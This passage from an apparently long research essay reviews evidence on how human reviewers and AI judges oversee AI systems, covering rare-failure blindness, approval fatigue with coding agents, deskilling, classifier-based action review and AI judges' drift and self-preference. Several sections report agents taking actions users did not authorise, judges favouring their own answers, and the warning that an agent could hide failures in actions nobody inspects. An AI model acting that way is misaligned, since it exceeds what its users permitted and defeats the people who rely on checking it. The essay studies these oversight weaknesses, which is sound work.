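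The proposed explanation is that people track different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a person notices that she hardly ever says "blue" any more, suspects she has become too cautious, and says it more often. With feedback, she notices which errors she makes. When targets are rare, most of her errors are false alarms, because nearly everything she sees is a non-target. In the first row of the table above, the reviewer makes 155 false alarms and 3 misses, so she would learn to flag less if she were shown all her mistakes.

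Feedback can keep affecting people after it stops. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. The concept of a rounded shape widened only for people who started without feedback. Those who had already done the task with feedback seemed to keep the cautious criterion they had learned then.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, repeated the test with pictures of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. The participants were 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50 to 20 percent, both groups raised their criterion for calling a cell cancerous if they were getting feedback, though the professionals raised it less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Professionals who started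 without feedback were reluctant to call cells cancerous from the beginning, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

In the meta-analysis, feedback on every trial enlarged the shift by 0.97 standard deviations, though the plausible range runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback summarized over a block of trials made no clear difference, but all six results for block feedback came from one publication. In searches for well-defined targets, withholding feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

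People can also learn that targets are rare by being told. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students knew the share of cancerous cells in each block and got no feedback in the main part. When the share was 10 percent, they missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. If each of three independent reviewers catches 40 percent of faults, a majority vote catches only 35 percent, because at least two reviewers have to catch the same fault.

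### Two predictions for AI review

As a model improves, its reviewers may approve a larger share of its remaining failures, or they may flag more harmless outputs. The experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the conditions of the job.

| Condition | Favours missing real failures | Favours flagging harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on verdicts | Prompt and regular | None |
| Knowledge of the failure rate | Reviewer knows that failures are rare | Reviewer can only guess |
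| Definition of a failure | Clear, such as a wrong total | Vague, such as a condescending tone |

A single reviewer could therefore overlook a wrong total in a financial summary while becoming fussier about its tone. Voters on Chatbot Arena, who had no feedback or clear definition of a bad answer, grew harsher as models improved, though other causes could explain the change.

Feedback at work is also less complete than in the laboratory. A code reviewer who blocks a sound change will probably get a complaint from its author within the hour, but if she approves a faulty one, she may hear about it months later or never. Such one-sided feedback could raise her criterion even more than a full list of her mistakes would, although none of these experiments tested that.

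Extending the results on dots and cells to AI review is an inference, because no study here followed people reviewing a language model as its failures became rarer but otherwise stayed the same. The closest is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* by Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024). Participants looked for a perfect letter T among near-copies, helped by a simulated AI system that drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The researchers varied the system's accuracy from 50 to 95 percent. When the system was very accurate, people were less likely to notice its errors, and they found a missed T harder to spot than a wrongly placed box.

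Participants got no feedback, so an explanation based on feedback alone wouldn't predict this. But the target was well defined, which makes missed failures more likely. People may also have searched less because they trusted a system that was nearly always right, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that trust from the effect of rarity.

Reviewers can miss many AI errors even when errors aren't rare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, and participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Challenges for human oversight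 in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found that making physicians form their own assessment didn't improve their oversight. A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence that rarity has changed a reviewer. Showing such a change would require comparing that rate with the same reviewer's miss rate on similar errors when they were common.

AI reviewers respond to the failure rate too, at least when someone tells them what it is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model check AI-written financial summaries against company accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an undetected error as 10 hours lost. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. The model checked more as the stated rate rose, though not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. Below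 4.5 percent, checking less is the right response to those figures, so a drop in checking isn't a fault in itself.

### Review when output doubles

A better model also gives reviewers more to review. In June 2025, a software company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product.

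The company came close to its target after ten months. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

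The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total volume had tripled, so the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold on these figures.

If careful review had been keeping out many bad changes, the company should have had to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Instead, that share fell slightly. Each developer's count of reversals rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, but the count of all changes rose to 1.8 times. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He et al. caution that reversals are a short-term measure, which misses unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain. A company that checks its code less closely may also find fewer reasons to reverse changes.

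The study doesn't show that reviewers became careless. An approval without comment may mean that the reviewer read the change and found nothing wrong. Changes labelled as AI-written got about 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to being merged into the company's code. Much of the decline in human review came from the company's decision to route changes to automated review. Since the share of changes that were reversed stayed nearly the same, the case is a better test of workload than of rare failures.

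*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers say the extra volume of code can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. About 80 percent of changes without signs of AI use got a human review throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how people treat AI-written code. For changes by people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

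### Planting known failures

If reviewers start missing failures because failures are rare, a company could plant some. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which adds stored pictures of guns or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require this practice. They also found that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful.

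*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. The T was present in 10 percent of 250 real trials. Some students also got 50 extra trials, scattered among the real ones, that always contained a T and ended with feedback. Others got the extra trials in one block in the middle, and half of those trials contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Earlier attempts to reduce the effect by filming people, delaying their answers or showing them which areas they hadn't looked at had mostly failed.

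The benefit was limited to familiar targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planted Ts mainly helped them find Ts. Eye tracking suggested that the planted trials drew their gaze towards shapes resembling the planted target but didn't make them search more of the display. A further experiment suggested that the planted trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback.

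For AI review, this means planting invented citations should help reviewers catch other invented citations but may do little to help them catch a kind of failure nobody has thought of yet. The evidence from medicine is also mixed, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image.

The best evidence from AI data work is the field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical labelling platform. Its 290 participants classified images of blood cells and received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Of the other images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20 to 50 percent, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. The extra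 false alarms are worth accepting when failures are rare and dangerous, but a reviewer who is already behind may not have time for them.

Known items can also be used to correct verdicts afterward. Some participants gave a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the known images to measure how far the group's average underestimated the chance of cancer, then adjusted its answers on the other images accordingly. When 20 percent of the known images were cancerous, the adjusted answers missed about 9 percent of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. Majority votes missed 28 percent. When the researchers adjusted each person's answers separately, without correcting the group's average, the group missed more than half of the cancerous cells.

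Planting faults takes up reviewers' time. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, adding 100 planted faults raises the faulty share to 10 percent, and adding 320 raises it to 25 percent. In return, the company learns how many faults its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from ordinary outputs. If they catch 70 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 60 and 80 percent. To tell whether a fall in that rate comes from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion, the company also needs to know how often they flag outputs that are known to be sound.

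## How trust changes how much people check

A reviewer can catch failures only in the work she checks, and how much she checks depends largely on how much she trusts the AI system. Her trust depends on what her earlier checks found. If she checks less because the system has done well, she collects less evidence that could show her when it starts to do badly.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on why people use automated systems too much or too little. They treated trust as a guide to reliance, which is what a person does, such as leaving an autopilot on. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as a language model is for almost everyone.

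Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Over-reliance, which Lee and See called misuse, means depending on a system for things it can't be trusted to do. Under-reliance, which they called disuse, means rejecting help the system could give. Kraus et al. (2019) describe drivers who distrust an automated car and keep control themselves, even though the car could drive more efficiently and safely.

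A well-calibrated person may check a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does. If a check takes one minute and a missed error takes 100 minutes to fix, checking everything is worthwhile only if more than 1 percent of the system's actions contain errors.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who expects it to work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Supervising an AI system often creates this competition for attention, because people delegate work so they can do something else in the meantime. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described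 scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Complacency and justified trust look the same from outside because both lead people to check less. Telling them apart requires knowing the system's current error rate, which gets harder as people check less.

### Three hundred clean checks

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A reviewer supervises an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. She checks its first 300 actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, her chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a rate above 1 percent is unlikely. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* checks with no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

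She starts checking one action in ten, chosen at random, which is sensible given the costs above. Then the company updates the agent, and its error rate rises to 3 percent. The table is calculated as if she recognizes every error in the actions she checks.

| Actions checked | Average number of actions until she catches an error | Errors by then | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 1 | 33 |
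| 1 in 10 | 333 | 10 | 33 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,333 | 100 | 33 |

She needs the same number of checks in every row. Her checks are as good as before, but they are further apart because she trusts the agent more, and it keeps making errors between them. These figures are averages, so she could do worse. When she checks one action in ten, there is a 5 percent chance that the agent takes 1,000 actions, about 30 of them errors, before she catches an error.

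The number of errors in the third column depends only on how often she checks. If the update had raised the error rate to just 0.3 percent and she had checked one action in ten, she would have caught an error after about 3,333 actions, but about ten errors would still have occurred by then. A company can therefore choose what share of actions to check based on how many errors it could tolerate before someone notices a problem, without knowing the error rate. If reviewers recognize only half of the errors they check, twice as many errors will occur before one is caught.

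The first error she catches may not change her mind either. By then she will have found one error in about 333 checks, which suggests an error rate of 0.3 percent, a tenth of the true rate. She would be wrong to count the 300 clean checks, because she made them on a version of the agent that no longer exists.

Under-reliance can hide evidence too. A developer who gives up on an agent after a bad week won't learn that the next version fixed the problem. But someone who keeps using the agent and checks everything will soon have plenty of evidence that she could check less. Excessive checking therefore tends to correct itself, unlike insufficient checking.

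### After someone notices a failure

The illustration assumes that reviewers go back to checking carefully after they find an error. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said this happened when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". An experiment after the interviews tested how long this effect lasts. Each of the 36 participants did six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was correct.

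Participants found and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Overall, they dealt with about the same share of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round (40 and 39 percent). The 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. If the result holds up in larger studies, a single failure may restore a reviewer's attention only until the agent next completes a task correctly.

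Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 28 percent of hidden defects before this and 51 percent afterwards. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that did the second half without seeing results. Participants didn't get better at recognizing when they had missed something. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and 79 percent of the hidden defects they failed to fix came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5.

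People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Skill in Python, the language used in the tasks, mattered more. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven members.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest dataset on how supervision changes with experience. At the time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, but they could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did it in more than 40 percent.

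Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, in which case fewer approvals would not mean less oversight. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

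The news site The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners, but they still don't interrupt nine turns in ten. The figures don't show whether experienced users watch as carefully as beginners. A beginner who dislikes a step can refuse it, but someone who has switched off approval requests can only interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise even if everyone's attention stayed the same.

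The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Only these heavy users contributed to the figures for long experience, whereas the figures for beginners included everyone.

People's reasons for interrupting are more informative. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an independent survey of 203 developers. Of these, 65 percent said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.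 Experienced users may well be monitoring actively, but mostly to check whether the work is heading in the right direction. If an agent reads a file of passwords on the way to a correct result, they have no reason to interrupt, and the finished code won't show that it happened.

The survey gives further reasons to doubt that people make up for fewer approvals in other ways. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access.

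In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The researchers suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey collected self-reports at one time from an unrepresentative sample, so it can't show that trust caused anyone to check less.

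People with well-calibrated trust would also supervise a system somewhat less as it improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent needed less correction, people were right to correct it less. The figures don't show whether they also missed a larger share of the remaining errors.

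### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew which action was bad. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

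A person who sees every request but refuses only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands lets through about as many as someone who properly checks one request in seven and approves the rest unread. If she refuses 5 percent, she lets through as many as someone who checks one in twenty. In either case, a company that counts approvals would record that a human had reviewed every request.

Several features of the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would not have harmed them. Each saw just one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and the previous section showed that people miss rare problems more often. Testers who had got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start, unless the researchers placed the dangerous command at random. And Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product.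 Still, 13.6 percent is so low that the exaggeration would have to be very large for the true rate to be adequate.

The decline within a session may come from tiredness or a habit of clicking rather than from growing trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, as well as trust. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a person may approve a request only because she is tired from handling earlier ones.

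Real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands that users are right to approve, so the approval rate alone reveals little about how attentive they are. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user cares about, while a permission request may concern a line of code whose effects she can't see, and rejecting it delays her work.

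Many people stop reading the requests altogether. By the summer of 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. In the illustration, that sets the share of checks to zero, so the reviewer never catches an error.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak review by users had contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it examined. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for instance by naming a script without saying what the script would do. These numbers can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people who used it without trouble had no incident to report.

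### Lost skill and lost vigilance

Reviewers who rely on an AI system for a long time may also lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who had used such a system became worse at examinations without it.

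The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the examinations done before AI became part of their routine, and in 22.4 percent of those done afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues put the plausible range for this fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the later rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the doctors' exposure to AI.

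The patients before and after were different people, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Something else may have changed at the centres during those months, such as the workload or the kind of patient. As The Decoder notes, the study also involved only one AI system and highly experienced doctors. Less experienced doctors might lose more skill because their skills are less settled, or they might lose less because they have less skill to begin with.

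A real decline could come from a loss of skill or a loss of vigilance, since either would lower the detection rate. A doctor who has lost skill searches as carefully as before but no longer recognizes a flat or unusual growth. One who has lost vigilance would still recognize it at once but searches less carefully, perhaps because she has got used to waiting for a mark on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues concluded that exposure to AI might negatively affect doctors' behaviour, which leaves both explanations open. A comment in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), went further and called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The study's data don't justify this stronger claim, because they show what the doctors found but not why they missed the rest.

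A follow-up could show the same doctors recorded examinations and ask them to search as thoroughly as they can. If they found as many adenomas as they did before using AI, they would still have their skill but have become less vigilant. This matters because a reminder or a shorter shift might restore a doctor's vigilance the same day, but she would have to practise without AI to regain a lost skill.

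Patients may still be better off with the AI system than without it. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a multicentre trial, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) found that AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate by 12.5 percent. If the system is always on, it may seem harmless for doctors to get worse at working without it.

A decline in a doctor's own ability to find adenomas matters more if she is supposed to catch what the AI misses. Suppose the AI overlooks 10 adenomas in every 100 and the doctor finds 7 of those, so together they miss 3. If her searching deteriorates until she finds only 5, they miss 5. The number they find together falls from 97 to 95, which hardly shows in the clinic's results, but the number of missed adenomas rises by two thirds. A company that measures only how well its reviewers and AI system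 perform together could overlook a similar decline.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents are already becoming less able to do it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work get less practice at the work they have to judge. This decline could also affect the AI system, they suggest. A tired overseer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, the developer treats her approvals as a sign of success, and training produces more such summaries. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Much of their evidence for lost ability comes from other activities, such as writing essays with an AI assistant.

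Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes many steps that the person has to follow as they happen. People can also adapt only to errors they find out about, and the illustration suggests that this is harder with agents. Someone who uses a poor search result often finds out soon afterwards, but someone who approves a harmful command may never connect it with the damage.

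### What might help people check better

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, such as enforced breaks and separating the person who approves an output from the person who benefits from it, but they don't test them. Other studies provide some evidence on a few of the remedies, and it is less encouraging than such a long list might suggest.

An explanation can help if it shows a reviewer something she can verify. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve four risky types of action without a close look, though this may be because careful people are more inclined to look at diffs. An explanation that only argues for an answer can do harm. In the earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made a model's arguments more convincing even when its answers were wrong. Mitchell and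 colleagues add that users rarely read explanations in detail and may take them as a starting point for their own view.

An AI system could signal when it is unsure, so that people check the right things. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A reviewer who learns to check only when the agent asks has no protection against errors it makes confidently. A trial of whether such signals help would have to compare how many confident errors people catch with and without the signals.

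A reviewer who records her own verdict before she sees the AI's can't simply copy the AI. However, the study of medical diagnosis in the previous section found that making physicians form their own assessment didn't improve their oversight. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people always answered before they saw the AI's answer, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. Judging first may keep the AI from influencing a single verdict, but the reviewer's standard may still shift over hundreds of verdicts.

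People could write down once what an agent may do, instead of deciding on each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as phoning an airport unasked or reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either approval of each action or automated review by a model. They also report that people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions as they came up. People find it hard to recognize that an action is unauthorized when it looks useful, whether they judge it in advance or on the spot.

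The case for random audits rests more on arithmetic than on trials. If the reviewer in the illustration examines one in ten of the first 1,000 actions after an update, she makes 100 checks. She could instead examine the first 100 actions and none of the next 900. If the error rate has risen to 3 percent, both methods give her a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error. But if she examines the first 100, she would catch the first error after about 33 actions on average, rather than after about 333, when about ten errors would have occurred.

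Checking everything after an update works only if she knows about the update. An agent can also become less reliable because its surroundings change, for example when a team gives it a new kind of task. So she needs to keep making some random checks, however well the agent has done. They should be random because reviewers who pick what looks odd will miss errors that look normal. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that could predict which actions people inspect might hide its failures in the others. Checks also require a record of what the agent did, and only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions.

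An audit comes too late if an action can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, people would see far fewer requests, and each would be more worth reading. The estimate relies on a Claude model classifying actions one at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

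**Handing the checks to another model.** In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second model, called a classifier, checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own settings and a model graded the harm.

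The classifier returns decisions to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty with such arrangements in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which Mitchell and colleagues take as their starting point. As a machine handles more by itself, its operator gets less practice, and the cases it passes to her get harder. A developer who has approved nothing for a month would get her first request just when the classifier has found something wrong.

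## AI judges, and how to tell which side moved

When a developer updates the model behind an AI judge, the judge's standard can change suddenly. A company whose scores then fall has to work out whether its AI system got worse or its judge got stricter. The most promising way to tell is to have the judge regularly rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed set of outputs.

AI judges also change for different reasons than people do. A judge usually carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so it can't slowly get used to what it reads. Its standard changes when someone updates the model or rewrites its instructions. The AI systems it scores could influence those updates, for instance if the developer trains the next judge on text those systems wrote, but the studies below don't examine that influence. They are evidence that AI judges change, but much weaker evidence that the systems they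 oversee cause the change.

### What an update does to a judge

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty AI models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, on its official form. Ratings ran from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). In the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82 percent of papers a 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, released in September, gave 12 percent those ratings. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31 percent of their reviews. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up.

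The two versions still ranked the 57 papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the update looks mostly like severity drift.

Guo also tested whether the newer version found more faults or just scored the same faults more harshly. Guo removed the ratings from both versions' reviews and had each version rate both sets of critiques. Averaged over the two scorers, the share of 3s and 4s was 35 percentage points lower with the newer version's critiques than with the older one's. The newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. A third model found that the papers' text supported 83 percent of the newer version's points and 87 percent of the older one's. Some of the added strictness may therefore come from a more thorough reading.

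A new version of an AI judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Of the five version changes in the study, three lowered the scores and two raised them, by between 19 and 133 points. The twelve judges' average scores spanned 219 points, yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A company that chose a judge by its correlation with human scores wouldn't notice how strict it was.

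An update can also change some scores more than others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available models on research proposals and distinguished three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What happens to the scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | They all shift, and the order stays the same | Recalibrate the new judge |
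| Order | Some proposals trade places | Rescore old work or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Nearly all proposals get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen's update was mainly a change of origin, towards leniency. Gemma's was a change of order, because the new version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. Mistral's new version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone who read a few of them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

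### Judges that don't follow a changed criterion

A company can also try to change a judge's standard by rewriting its criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts change when its criteria do. They gave a judge a medical conversation, an AI's answer and one criterion, and recorded whether the answer passed. Then they reversed the criterion's meaning and changed nothing else. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers by one model and 32.2 percent for answers by another.

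The judge also missed changes in the answers. When Bagaria and colleagues replaced an answer written to meet a criterion with one written to violate it, the verdict flipped in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs.

These figures come from one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't show how often the best current judges fail. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them, but some may still not have been exact opposites. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose", so a judge would be right to give the same verdict on both.

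Guo's results suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models. When Guo told the judges that about 30 percent of papers are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5 still gave only 12 percent of papers a 3 or 4. Opus 4.6's share rose from 82 to 92 percent, further from the target. A company that rewrites its judge's instructions therefore has to check that the verdicts changed as intended.

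### Judges that share origins with the systems they score

An AI judge may favour answers that resemble its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one.

A model that often ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer. To separate quality from favouritism, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality doesn't explain a difference between them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol.

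Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competing answers, but the other judges also usually ranked them near the top, so its measured favouritism was just under one place. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced favouritism by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent it. The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it's unclear whether a model or its seven rivals judged that model's answers more accurately.

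Some of the older evidence for self-preference is weaker than it looked. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that when a judge gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and so may pick its own by chance. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant after this correction.

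Uncertainty of this kind can't explain the largest effects that Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in the middle on average. Random ranking would look like favouritism in the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel ranked near the bottom. But it would move Claude Opus 5's answers down from the top and hardly change the average rank of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was already near the middle.

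An AI judge can favour answers from related models as well as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four model families, with no judge scoring its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, measured by the probability the judge assigned to each token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent, which fits the idea that judges favour familiar text but doesn't prove it.

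If a company trains a system to score highly with such a judge, the system's answers may come to resemble the judge's own without becoming more accurate.

### Judges checking judges

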